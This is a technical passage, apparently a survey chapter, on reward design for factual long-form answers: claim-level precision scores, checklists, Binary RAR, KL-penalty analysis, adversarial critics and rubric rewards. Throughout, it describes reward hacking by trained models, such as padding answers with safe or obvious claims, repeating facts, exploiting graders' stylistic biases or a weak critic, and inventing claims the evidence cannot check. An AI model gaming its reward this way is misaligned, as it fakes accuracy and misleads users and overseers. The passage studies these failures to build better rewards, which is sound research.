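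The final model had λ set to zero, so its reward contained no explicit detail term. Chen and colleagues also trained versions with other settings, which show more clearly what each term does:

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
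| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The version trained on precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and many more supported claims than the original model, but it also has the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues read its answers and found that it had raised the first two scores with general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. The reply about Leon Wildes that turned into an account of immigration law was an extreme case of this.

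Adding the relevance term to precision raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points. A model trained with the relevance term and ten times more weight on detail made 88% more supported claims than the original, but the judge again preferred its answers less than half the time (45.7%).

Much of the precision gain doesn't depend on this reward. Chen and colleagues also trained a model on fixed pairs of answers to prefer the more precise one in each pair. It reached a precision of 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. So the relevance term seems to help by keeping answers useful rather than by making them more accurate.

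These results call for caution because the training reward and the final test both used versions of VeriScore, although with different underlying models, and no people checked the answers. Another team also failed to reproduce the result, as a later section describes.

### Rewarding what the model already knows

Li and colleagues handle coverage with a checklist of specific facts for each question, instead of choosing a number K. The checklist is limited to facts the model can already produce. Before training, they have the base model answer each question eight times, split the answers into claims and check those claims against Wikipedia. They keep the supported claims and remove duplicates and unimportant ones. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this left about 11 facts per question.

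During training, another model compares the answer with the checklist and marks each fact as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Three scores follow:

- checklist recall = consistent ÷ (consistent + contradicted + missing)
- checklist precision = consistent ÷ (consistent + contradicted), or zero if the answer touches none of the facts
- truthfulness = the average score that a separate small model gives to the answer's claims

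The truthfulness model learned from the base model's own claims, some supported and some refuted by Wikipedia. It covers statements that aren't on the checklist and runs no searches. The full reward is a weighted sum of the three scores, plus smaller terms for general quality, format and length. The published objective also includes a KL penalty, but the listed reinforcement learning settings turn it off.

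Unlike K, a checklist gives no credit for facts about the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppose the checklist held all ten facts about Tolland and the truthfulness model made no mistakes. Li and colleagues preferred weights of 0.25 for recall, 0.25 for checklist precision and 0.5 for truthfulness. With these weights, the vague answer would score 0.5 and the detailed, short and padded answers would all score exactly 0.8, so only the quality and length terms could separate those three. Li and colleagues also tried weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which would give the detailed answer 0.8 and the short and padded ones 0.68. So even with a good checklist, the ranking depends on how the designer weighs missing facts against wrong ones.

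Their experiments show the same trade-off. The table gives the 14-billion-parameter model's results on FActScore's biographies and on LongWiki, a test about Wikipedia subjects, and its win rates on LongFact, judged by GPT-4.1.

| Training reward | FActScore (%) | LongWiki recall at 32 | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8 | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
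| FActScore | 54.8 | 0.532 | 0.473 | 54.7 |
| Checklist scores only | 48.8 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8 |
| Preferred mixture | 61.2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6 |

Rewarding truthfulness alone produced the most precise model, but that model supplied far fewer facts, and the judge usually preferred the base model's answers. The checklist alone improved coverage but did little for accuracy. The mixture improved on the base model on every measure and beat the model trained directly on FActScore at the FActScore test.

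Win rates near 95% look less impressive because the opponent was a base model shown only ten examples of how to answer. But the method also helped a model already tuned to follow instructions. That model's FActScore rose from 61.1% to 65.0%, and on LongFact its recall at 64 rose from 0.412 to 0.686 while its precision rose slightly.

Building the checklists and training the supporting models took about 20 hours. Scoring an answer then took about two seconds, compared with nearly eleven for FActScore or VeriScore on the same parallel setup. However, the reward can't encourage anything the base model didn't say in its eight attempts. Li and colleagues say this is deliberate, because they want the model to express what it has learned rather than guess.

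### The same text, split differently

All of these scores depend on counting claims, and there is no agreed way to count them. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which could be one claim or three. The way a sentence is split can also change its score. In "Tolland, born in Hull in 1931, designed the Skerry Sound suspension bridge, which opened in 1971", only the last date is wrong. If the sentence is split into two claims, one about her birth and one about the bridge, its precision is 0.5. If it is split into five ("born in Hull", "born in 1931", "designed the bridge", "it is a suspension bridge" and "it opened in 1971"), its precision is 0.8.

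In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how the method of splitting text into claims affects the score. They split the same biographies, written by twelve language models, in seven ways. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1% to 35.3%. The lowest score came from a method based on grammatical parsing, which produced claims such as "Rights are civil". The other six methods had average scores between 33.0% and 35.3%, and all six ranked GPT-4 above ChatGPT, while the parsing method reversed the order.

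This criticism only partly applies to a training reward. GRPO compares answers to the same question with each other, so a splitter that lowers every score by the same amount does no harm. But a splitter that favors some writing styles is harmful, because a model could raise its reward by wording safe facts so that they split into many claims and doubtful ones so that they stay whole.

A better splitter would reduce the problem. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support, and they rate splitters by how many supported claims each one produces. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, objects that a splitter could get a high rating by paraphrasing the same claim repeatedly. Huang proposes training the splitter by reinforcement learning instead, rewarding it for covering the whole text, adding nothing to it and avoiding overlap. The model that measures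 these qualities was right 99% of the time on Huang's own test data but only 72% on MultiNLI, a standard test of entailment, so it may work much less well on text unlike its training data.

Some researchers doubt that splitting is worthwhile. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims before checking them against a document brought no consistent gain in accuracy and cost two to four times as much. But that experiment judged each whole claim only as right or wrong, so it doesn't count against splitting as a way to give partial credit. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting mixed and reports no criterion that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth.

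### Repeated and obvious claims

Precision is also easy to inflate on purpose. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They fine-tuned two models to write biographies full of obvious statements and two to write repetitive ones. One of the models, GPT-2, dates from 2019 and has little factual knowledge, but its biographies full of obvious statements had a FActScore of 82.2%, compared with 54.0% for ordinary biographies by the much stronger Mistral-7B.

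Core, their remedy, works between the splitting and checking steps and keeps only some of the claims. It starts from a list of bland statements that would be true of almost any subject, such as "the topic is a person" or "the topic exists". A second model estimates how likely each claim is to be true given the bland statements, and the claim's weight is

weight = −log(probability of the claim, given the bland statements)

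A claim with a 90% chance of being true anyway has a weight of about 0.1, while one with a 1% chance has a weight of 4.6. Core drops claims that the bland statements entail. From the rest, it chooses the set with the highest total weight, subject to the rule that no claim in the set entails another, so repeating a fact or restating it more loosely gets no extra credit. It also requires a minimum share of the chosen claims to follow from the original text, since splitters sometimes produce claims the text doesn't support. The grader then checks the chosen claims as usual.

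With Core, GPT-2's obvious biographies scored 0.7% and Mistral's ordinary ones scored 49.6%. Mistral's obvious biographies fell from 83.0% to 36.2%, and its repetitive ones from 78.0% to 21.9%. Core also penalizes answers that list every possibility. If an answer says that a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails, its ordinary precision is 50%. Its score with Core is zero, because Core keeps the combined claim that the coin landed both ways, which is false.

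This is good evidence that a grader can detect bland and repetitive text. It is weaker evidence that a grader can detect padding, which can be full of surprising facts. The year the Golden Gate Bridge opened is specific and doesn't follow from "Tolland is a person", so the basic version of Core would keep it. Jiang and colleagues offer an optional relevance filter, but the filter depends on a language model's judgment, as does the relevance term of Chen and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues also tested Core on text from models already tuned to game the older scores. A policy trained against Core itself might exploit other weaknesses, and they don't promise that Core would catch every kind of gaming.

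### True claims that mislead together

Even if every claim in an answer is true, distinct and relevant, the answer may lead a reader to believe something false. Suppose a biography says, "Tolland's bridge opened in 1968. She devised a damper that stops long bridge decks swaying." Many readers would conclude that her own bridge had swayed. Both sentences could be true even if she designed the damper for somebody else's bridge, and a grader that checks them separately would give full marks. *SoK* treats this as a limit of logical checking, because the reader infers the false claim from text that never states it.

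*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a test for this kind of failure, called MontageLie. The test uses books and transcripts of television series, each paired with a correct summary. A language model rewrites the summaries so that the individual claims stay correct but the overall story no longer matches the source. A grader passes only if it detects the mismatch, which it can't do by checking each event separately.

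The grader could also treat the connections between events as claims, and check what happened first and what caused what. VeriScore does this in part by keeping details of time and place attached to an event. But it extracts claims from one sentence at a time, and an answer may imply a misleading connection without stating it in any sentence. Stated connections are also hard to check. Song and colleagues cite the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Search results may confirm the impeachment without settling whether it set the precedent, and a missing link of this kind was one of the two reasons their human checkers left claims unsettled. A grader that required support for every connection would therefore mark many sound explanations as unsupported, and training a model on its scores would encourage the model to list events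 instead of explaining them.

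## Giving no reward to an answer with any error

With partial credit, a model can raise its score by adding safe claims while keeping doubtful ones. Adding ten more true statements about bridges to the detailed Tolland biography would raise its precision from 0.8 to 0.9 without correcting either of its two wrong dates. Some researchers conclude that models learn to game partial credit itself, and propose a reward of 1 for an answer with no errors and 0 for any other. Under that rule, the ten extra statements would not raise the reward, and the model would have to correct the two dates or leave them out.

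### One judgment on the whole answer

The leading example is Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR, which dates from October 2025. It works in four steps:

1. The developers take requests that people have sent to chatbots and keep those that call for checkable facts.
2. Before training, they search the web once for each request and store up to ten pages. They discard requests with fewer than three reliable pages.
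3. When the policy writes an answer, a keyword search picks eight passages from the stored pages, each a few hundred words long.
4. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the passages beside the whole answer. It gives 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.

The grader doesn't split the answer into claims, so a model can't increase its reward by wording facts so that they split favourably. The grading instructions also count wrong causes and a wrong order of events as errors, so the grader can in principle catch some of the false connections that claim-by-claim checking misses.

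The grader counts a claim as an error only if the passages contradict it, so an answer can include claims they don't mention and still be rewarded. This makes an all-or-nothing rule workable. Song and colleagues found that search results supported 55% of claims and contradicted 3%. If those rates held independently for each claim in a 20-claim answer, the chance that search results support all 20 would be about six in a million, while the chance that they contradict none would be 54%.

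"I don't know" also gets a reward of 1, because it contradicts nothing. The usual reward for short questions gives it 0, the same as a wrong answer.

The table shows the scores of the four answers about Tolland, assuming that the stored pages give the correct dates. The last column treats the four answers as one GRPO group.

| Answer | Contradictions | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 2 | 0 | −1.73 |
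| Short | 0 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Vague | 0 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Padded | 0 | 1 | +0.58 |

The padded answer scored higher than the short one under the claim-level rewards, but here they tie. Training on this group would still make the most useful answer, the detailed one, rarer because its wrong dates earn it no reward. The other three all earn 1, so the reward can't distinguish between them. If the detailed answer had its dates right, all four would earn 1 and the policy would learn nothing from this group.

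### Why silence scores best

Suppose an answer contains n claims, each true with probability p independently of the others, and the grader catches every error. The chance of earning the reward is

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

| Claims | p = 0.95 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

A model that is right about each fact 95% of the time would earn the reward for only about a third of its 20-claim answers. Each added claim multiplies the chance of reward by p, the probability that the claim is correct, so adding claims can never raise that chance. If this were the only reward, a model could maximise it by declining every request.

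Assuming that each fact is right or wrong independently of the others overstates the problem somewhat, because a model that knows a subject well tends to get many facts about it right together. This correlation doesn't change the direction of the effect.

### What the KL penalty adds

In practice, the KL penalty keeps the model talking. To see what the reward and the penalty ask for together, take a single question. Let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability for answer y, π(y) the policy's probability, and r(y) the reward. The best policy maximises

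Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

subject to the probabilities π(y) adding up to 1. The solution is the formula that Lambert gives, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches it in a few steps. Add a constant c (a Lagrange multiplier) to enforce the constraint, then set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β × [log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) + 1] + c = 0

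Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y) ÷ β + a constant, and therefore

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

When the reward is 1 for an error-free answer and 0 for any other, the best policy is the reference model with the probability of every error-free answer multiplied by exp(1 ÷ β) and all probabilities then rescaled to add up to 1. If the reference model is three times as likely to write one error-free answer as another, the best policy is too.

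Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the consequences. If A is the share of the reference model's answers that are error-free, the share under the best policy is

A × exp(1 ÷ β) ÷ (1 − A + A × exp(1 ÷ β))

To make 90% of answers error-free, β must be about 0.23 if 10% of the reference model's answers are error-free, and about 0.45 if 50% are. As β shrinks towards zero, answers with errors disappear, and the policy approaches the reference model conditioned on the grader finding no error. This is equivalent to sampling from the reference model and discarding every answer that fails, which leaves the rest in their original proportions. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* makes the general version of this point in its title, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

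This is a much better target than silence. It underlies the claim in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a later paper on Binary RAR, that the method preserves the distribution of error-free answers. The claim is correct, but it doesn't mean that answers keep their length, because long answers fail more often. Suppose the reference model writes answers of 2, 10 and 20 claims equally often:

| Claims in the answer | Share before | Share after, p = 0.95 | Share after, p = 0.8 |
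|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 49% | 84% |
| 10 | 33% | 32% | 14% |
| 20 | 33% | 19% | 2% |

Giving no reward to an answer with any error shrinks the average answer from nearly 11 claims to about 8 on subjects the model has learned well, and to between 3 and 4 on subjects it hasn't. This rule also favours vague wording.

Abstention follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose the reference model says "I don't know" 1% of the time and otherwise writes 20 claims. After conditioning, it abstains about 3% of the time when p is 0.95 and 47% of the time when p is 0.8. So the policy learns to abstain mostly on subjects it knows little about, without being told which those are. The lay summary of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* goes further and says that models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers, but neither the theory nor the experiments support this.

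### What training did to Qwen3-8B

The developers trained Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, with Binary RAR and separately with a VeriScore reward. They measured the share of unsupported claims in the models' biographies and in their answers to WildHallucinations, a set of requests about people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. They also tested the models on two sets of short-answer questions, PopQA, which covers people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model judges the overall quality of the answers.

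| Measure (%) | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, biographies | 76.2 | 51.7 | 45.8 |
| Unsupported claims, WildHallucinations | 47.6 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| Average of those two | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| Wrong answers, PopQA | 71.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| Wrong answers, GPQA | 50.0 | 41.1 | 28.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 |

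The two rewards reduced errors on long answers by similar amounts, and their results on WildHallucinations were almost equal. But the VeriScore reward made the model much less useful, lowering its AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while Binary RAR lowered it by less than one. The developers found that the VeriScore-trained model had shifted towards high-level statements that were true but not very informative. Binary RAR had a larger advantage on long answers with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, where 37.7% of claims were unsupported, compared with 46.9% for the VeriScore reward.

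Two details of the set-up strengthen the case for Binary RAR. The test of long answers used the same prompts for extracting and checking claims as the VeriScore reward did, so the VeriScore-trained model had the advantage of training on a measure close to the one used to test it. The developers also stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, to keep its usefulness from falling further. But their VeriScore reward appears to have lacked the relevance term that kept answers useful in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. The result is therefore good evidence against plain partial credit but weaker evidence against its best form.

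In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model dropped about 16 of its 21 unsupported claims. This is the most impressive result in the experiment, but the count of correct claims doesn't measure how specific they are, so it would stay the same if a biography replaced "1931" with "the 1930s".

On short questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time on PopQA and 27.5% on GPQA. Of the questions it attempted, it got 40.2% right on PopQA, up from 22.3%, and 60.9% on GPQA, up from 49.4%. But the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When the developers required an answer every time, accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so the model still had the knowledge.

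*Only Say What You Know*, from researchers at Peking University and Microsoft, reports less encouraging results. It trained four models with each reward and scored them by F1@K. Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 65.6 to 65.8 and slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's. Llama-3.1-8B gained much more, from 61.5 to 68.1. On all four models, the two rewards produced scores within a point of each other. The choice of measure doesn't easily explain why Qwen3-8B barely improved, since a model that dropped most of its unsupported claims and kept the supported ones would do clearly better on F1@K. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's score went from 39.90 to 40.05.

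### Changing one part at a time

The developers also trained versions with a weaker KL penalty or a different score. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.001, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers, which had few errors but did badly on AlpacaEval. Raising β to 0.003 fixed this.

The formula for the best policy doesn't predict that difference. At β = 0.003, the factor exp(1 ÷ β) is already about 10 to the power 145, so the optimum at either setting is practically the reference model with the faulty answers removed. Dymetman's explanation is that a real network usually can't represent that filtered distribution exactly. With a small β, the objective then favours whichever reachable policy fails least often, and the easiest way to fail rarely is to repeat a handful of safe answers.

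Dymetman shows this with a toy model that writes three symbols, choosing each based only on the one before. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. At β = 0.2, 97% of the trained model's outputs came from just three of the valid sequences, and at β = 0.1, 97% were a single valid sequence. Other policies within the same limits were much closer to the filtered distribution. Dymetman presents the extension to language models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. A simpler possibility is that a weaker penalty lets the policy drift further before training stops.

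*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that even the target distribution tends to concentrate on few answers when the KL penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards. Binary RAR keeps the reference model's relative odds among error-free answers, so it does not promote a fuller one that the reference model seldom writes. Some designers add a bonus for information density for this reason.

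The three alternative scores all made answers less useful:

- **VeriScore with a pass mark of 0.5.** The reward was 1 above the mark and 0 below it, but it remained sensitive to the style of the answer.
- **The share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict.** The model added correct statements that had less to do with the request.
- **A rating from 0 to 10.** The same grader read the whole answer but gave a graded score, and the model exploited its liking for certain styles.

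The pass-mark version is the most instructive because it shows that a yes-or-no reward isn't enough by itself. An answer with four true claims out of ten has a precision of 0.4, and adding three true but useless claims would raise it above 0.5. Such padding stops working only when the pass mark requires every claim to be true. The other two versions show that neither searching for contradictions nor reading the whole answer was enough without the all-or-nothing rule.

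Some support comes from a different field, training models for empathetic conversation. *Echo-N1* (2025) found that turning a graded preference score into a yes-or-no reward improved results and delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

### When every attempt contains an error

Sometimes every attempt in a group fails. This problem was part of the case for partial credit, and it remains a serious objection to Binary RAR. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends yes-or-no rewards only for tasks that are truly pass or fail and that the model already passes sometimes.

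The developers sampled eight answers per request, and how often all eight contain an error depends on the subject. If each answer has a 36% chance of being error-free, all eight fail only about 3% of the time. If each answer makes 20 claims, each with an 80% chance of being correct, all eight fail 91% of the time. An "I don't know" also earns the reward, so one abstention among seven flawed biographies gives GRPO something to reinforce. But on hard subjects, the first success the model learns from may well be a refusal.

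Even when training has a signal, a yes-or-no score discards information. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on a task where a model draws a box around an object in a picture. Models trained to pass a fixed level of overlap with the correct box did as well as one trained on the exact overlap when the test was lenient, but worse when the test was stricter than their own pass mark. Sampling more attempts per picture didn't help.

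Partial credit is safe in that task because overlap with the object is the goal. *What Broke & Why* itself advises choosing a smooth score that equals the goal, so that a model can't game it. Factual precision doesn't equal the goal, as the padded answer shows.

### Errors of different sizes

Binary RAR gives the same zero to a biography with the wrong year for a medal and to a medical answer with a dangerous dose. An answer with one error also gets the same zero as an answer with ten, so mistakes after the first don't reduce the reward further. If the rest of an answer has a chance q of being error-free, adding a claim that has probability p of being true lowers the expected reward by q × (1 − p). A doubtful claim therefore lowers the expected reward less when the rest of the answer is more likely to contain an error. A designer could weight errors by severity, but that would bring back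 partial credit and a grader's opinion about how much each error matters.

The developers deliberately give a refusal the same reward as a perfect answer. This has a similar drawback, because a reader who asks for a biography gets nothing from a refusal. The developers rely on the KL penalty to limit refusals, while other designers reward abstention less than a right answer but more than a wrong one.

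### What the stored pages leave out

The grader checks claims only against its passages, so an invented story about Tolland's childhood earns full marks if no page discusses her childhood. After training, more than a third of the claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies still lacked support, even though the reward penalised every contradiction the grader found. In principle, a policy could learn to invent claims specifically about topics that web pages don't cover.

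The argument for checking for contradictions is that requiring support, as VeriScore does, penalises true but obscure claims. When the search finds nothing relevant, a grader that checks for contradictions gives every answer the same reward, so GRPO does not change the policy.

False alarms are a separate problem, and they affect detailed answers most. If the grader wrongly marks 2% of true claims as contradicted, a flawless answer with 20 claims loses its reward a third of the time, while one with 2 claims loses it only 4% of the time.

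### Looking for the likeliest error

*RLAC* (2025) keeps the all-or-nothing goal but changes how the grader tests for it. An answer is free of errors exactly when its weakest claim is true, so it would be enough to find and check that claim. A second language model, the critic, names a claim that it expects to be wrong, and FActScore checks it against Wikipedia. If the claim fails, the critic gets 1 and the policy 0. If it holds up, the policy gets 1 and the critic 0. Training improves both models in turn. Because the critic can miss errors, an answer with many errors should fail more often than an answer with one, whereas a perfect all-or-nothing grader would always fail both.

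The prompt fixes the length of each biography at four or eight sentences, so the model can't avoid errors by writing nothing. With eight sentences, Qwen3-8B's correct claims rose from 22.5 to 24.3 per biography and its incorrect ones fell from 12.0 to 3.0. A rival method that checked every claim did about as well, with 25.1 correct and 3.8 incorrect, but needed nearly six times as many checks. The test covered only 50 people, so the small differences between the two methods' results may be due to chance.

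Even when answers have a fixed length, a model can put less into each sentence. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B against a critic that didn't learn, precision reached 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% reached with a learning critic. But the number of correct claims fell from 19.6 to 17.8, whereas with the learning critic it rose to 21.6. The policy had learned to exploit the weaknesses of the critic that didn't learn.

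## Grading against a rubric written for the question

A rubric specifies what a biography of Tolland should contain through weighted criteria, such as "says that Tolland designed the Skerry Sound suspension bridge", and a grader marks each one as met or not met. An all-or-nothing rule penalizes errors but doesn't specify what the biography should contain.

Rubrics address several problems that the other rewards don't. The criteria can cover completeness and relevance as well as truth. A doctor can write down once what a safe reply must include, and a model can apply that standard to thousands of attempts. The grader often doesn't need to search, because the criterion already contains the right year or dose. If an answer scores 0.7, anyone can look up which criteria it failed. *ARES* (2026), which trains models on automatically written rubrics, adds that separate marks for accuracy, risks,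 reasoning and clarity give GRPO a more informative training signal when an answer is only partly right.

### Earlier lists of expected facts

Researchers scored summaries and question-answering systems with such lists two decades ago. Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published the pyramid method in 2004. In this method, several people summarize the same documents, and annotators list the facts in their summaries. A fact's weight is the number of summaries that include it. If four people wrote about Tolland, and all of them mentioned the bridge but only one mentioned Glasgow, the bridge would count four times as much. A new summary's score is the total weight of its facts, divided by the highest total possible for that number of facts.

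TREC, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's yearly series of tests, took a similar approach in 2003 to questions about who someone was or what something was. An assessor listed short facts, called nuggets, and labelled each one "vital" or "okay". Recall depended only on the vital nuggets. Because counting all the other facts in an answer was impractical, precision depended on length. An answer was allowed 100 characters for each nugget it contained, and it lost precision if it was longer than that total.

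### Turning marks into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use this formula:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

The division makes rewards comparable between long and short rubrics. It makes no difference to GRPO, which rescales the rewards for each question. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives a more general version, in which the grader can score each criterion instead of answering yes or no.

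Some rubrics give negative weights to things an answer should avoid. The score is then usually divided by the sum of the positive weights alone, so a perfect answer still scores 1. Gunjal and colleagues instead reward the answer for avoiding the mistake, with criteria such as "The response avoids misinformation". Under GRPO the two methods are equivalent, because switching between them shifts and rescales every reward in the group in the same way.

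A question with one right answer can be graded with a rubric that has one criterion. For the sum of the primes below 20, the criterion is "the final answer is 77", its weight is 1, and the reward is 1 or 0. The same formula gives set recall if the rubric has five equally weighted criteria, one for each of Switzerland's neighbours, and Binary RAR if the only criterion is "contains nothing that the evidence contradicts". The formula therefore determines very little about the reward until someone chooses the criteria.

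Gunjal and colleagues compare two ways of combining the marks. In explicit aggregation, the grader judges each criterion separately and a program applies the formula. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the answer and the whole rubric together and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. They sampled 16 answers per question, and their rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. Explicit aggregation therefore needs about 120 judgments per question, while implicit aggregation needs 16.

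A single overall rating avoids having to choose numerical weights for the criteria, and it lets the grader consider how the criteria bear on one another. However, it is harder to inspect, because nobody can trace a lost point to a particular criterion.

Another drawback of adding up marks is that different patterns of marks can earn the same reward, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. With equal weights, a biography that mentions only the bridge and the damper scores the same as one that mentions only Tolland's birthplace and year of death. They instead use a method from exam statistics, which treats the pattern of right and wrong answers as evidence of a candidate's ability and some questions as more informative than others. This raised the average score on four test sets by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO. The method assumes that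 all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which is doubtful for a biography, because a model can have learned where Tolland was born without having learned about the damper.

*MatrixReward* (2026) keeps a weight for each criterion but adjusts that weight for each group of answers, based on how much the answers differ on the criterion and how closely scores on it follow scores on the other criteria.

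### What false claims cost

With ten equally weighted criteria, one for each expected fact about Tolland, the four sample answers score as follows. The last column treats them as one GRPO group.

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Reward after adding ten false claims | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +1.67 |
| Short | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.33 |
| Vague | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.00 |
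| Padded | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.33 |

Training on this group would lead the policy to write more answers like the detailed one and fewer like the other three. The all-or-nothing rule had the opposite effect. With equal weights and one criterion per needed fact, the rubric reward equals coverage, so false claims don't lower it.

The detailed answer would fail the same two criteria if it had left out the dates of the bridge and the medal instead of getting them wrong. So even a model with only a 5% chance of guessing the year of the medal correctly will score higher on average if it always guesses than if it leaves the year out.

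The rubric's author can change this by attaching a penalty to a wrong date. Suppose the right year earns 1 point, a wrong year loses c points and no year earns nothing. If the model's best guess is right with probability p, guessing pays when

p − (1 − p) × c > 0, or p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should give a year only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3 points, only if it is more than 75% sure.

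Penalties like this cover only the mistakes that the author anticipates. A general criterion, such as "makes a false statement about Tolland", would also catch the ten added claims. With a weight of −3, the detailed answer would score 0.5 and still rank first. With a weight of −7, it would score 0.1 and rank below the short answer. But a yes-or-no criterion subtracts the same amount for two false statements as for twelve. The grader would also need evidence about Tolland's whole life to apply it, so computing the reward would again require checking claims against sources.

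### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues built two training sets of about 20,000 questions each, one in medicine and one in science. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the science ones. Each model saw the question and a reference answer and had to write 7 to 20 criteria in four categories. For explicit aggregation, the researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls (mistakes to avoid) 0.9.

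They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. For comparison, they trained other copies on an overall rating with no rubric, a rating against the reference answer, and four criteria that were the same for every question.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with rating answers without a rubric, it raised scores by a relative 31% at most on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics by physicians, and by a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The generic criteria did worse than the question-specific ones because, according to Gunjal and colleagues, they missed what each question required. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers in training and on HealthBench, so some of the HealthBench gain may reflect that grader's biases. This is less of a concern for the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond.

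In a second experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4 |
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
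| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the grader a reference answer produced most of the improvement over a plain rating. Turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2 points. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses rating against a reference, but the difference in their table is only 0.3 points. Rubrics that a model wrote from good reference answers worked about as well as those written by physicians, which could reduce the cost of producing them.

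The breadth of the rubric mattered more than its weights. In another comparison, a model trained on full rubrics scored 37.2%, one trained only on essential criteria scored 34.9%, and one trained on rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8%. Leaving out the pitfall criteria did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are poor at predicting which mistakes an answer will contain. HealthBench may also have missed a change, because it too penalizes only the mistakes listed in its rubrics.

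Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers, even though each criterion is another chance to earn points. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model to follow complex instructions, using about seven expert-checked criteria per request. The average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while answers became 33% shorter. The researchers used the same 81 requests to choose the best version of the model and to calculate these figures, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. The task was also following instructions rather than getting facts right.

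### HealthBench and its physicians

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion covers one expectation, such as stating a fact correctly or sending a patient to urgent care, and carries positive or negative points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

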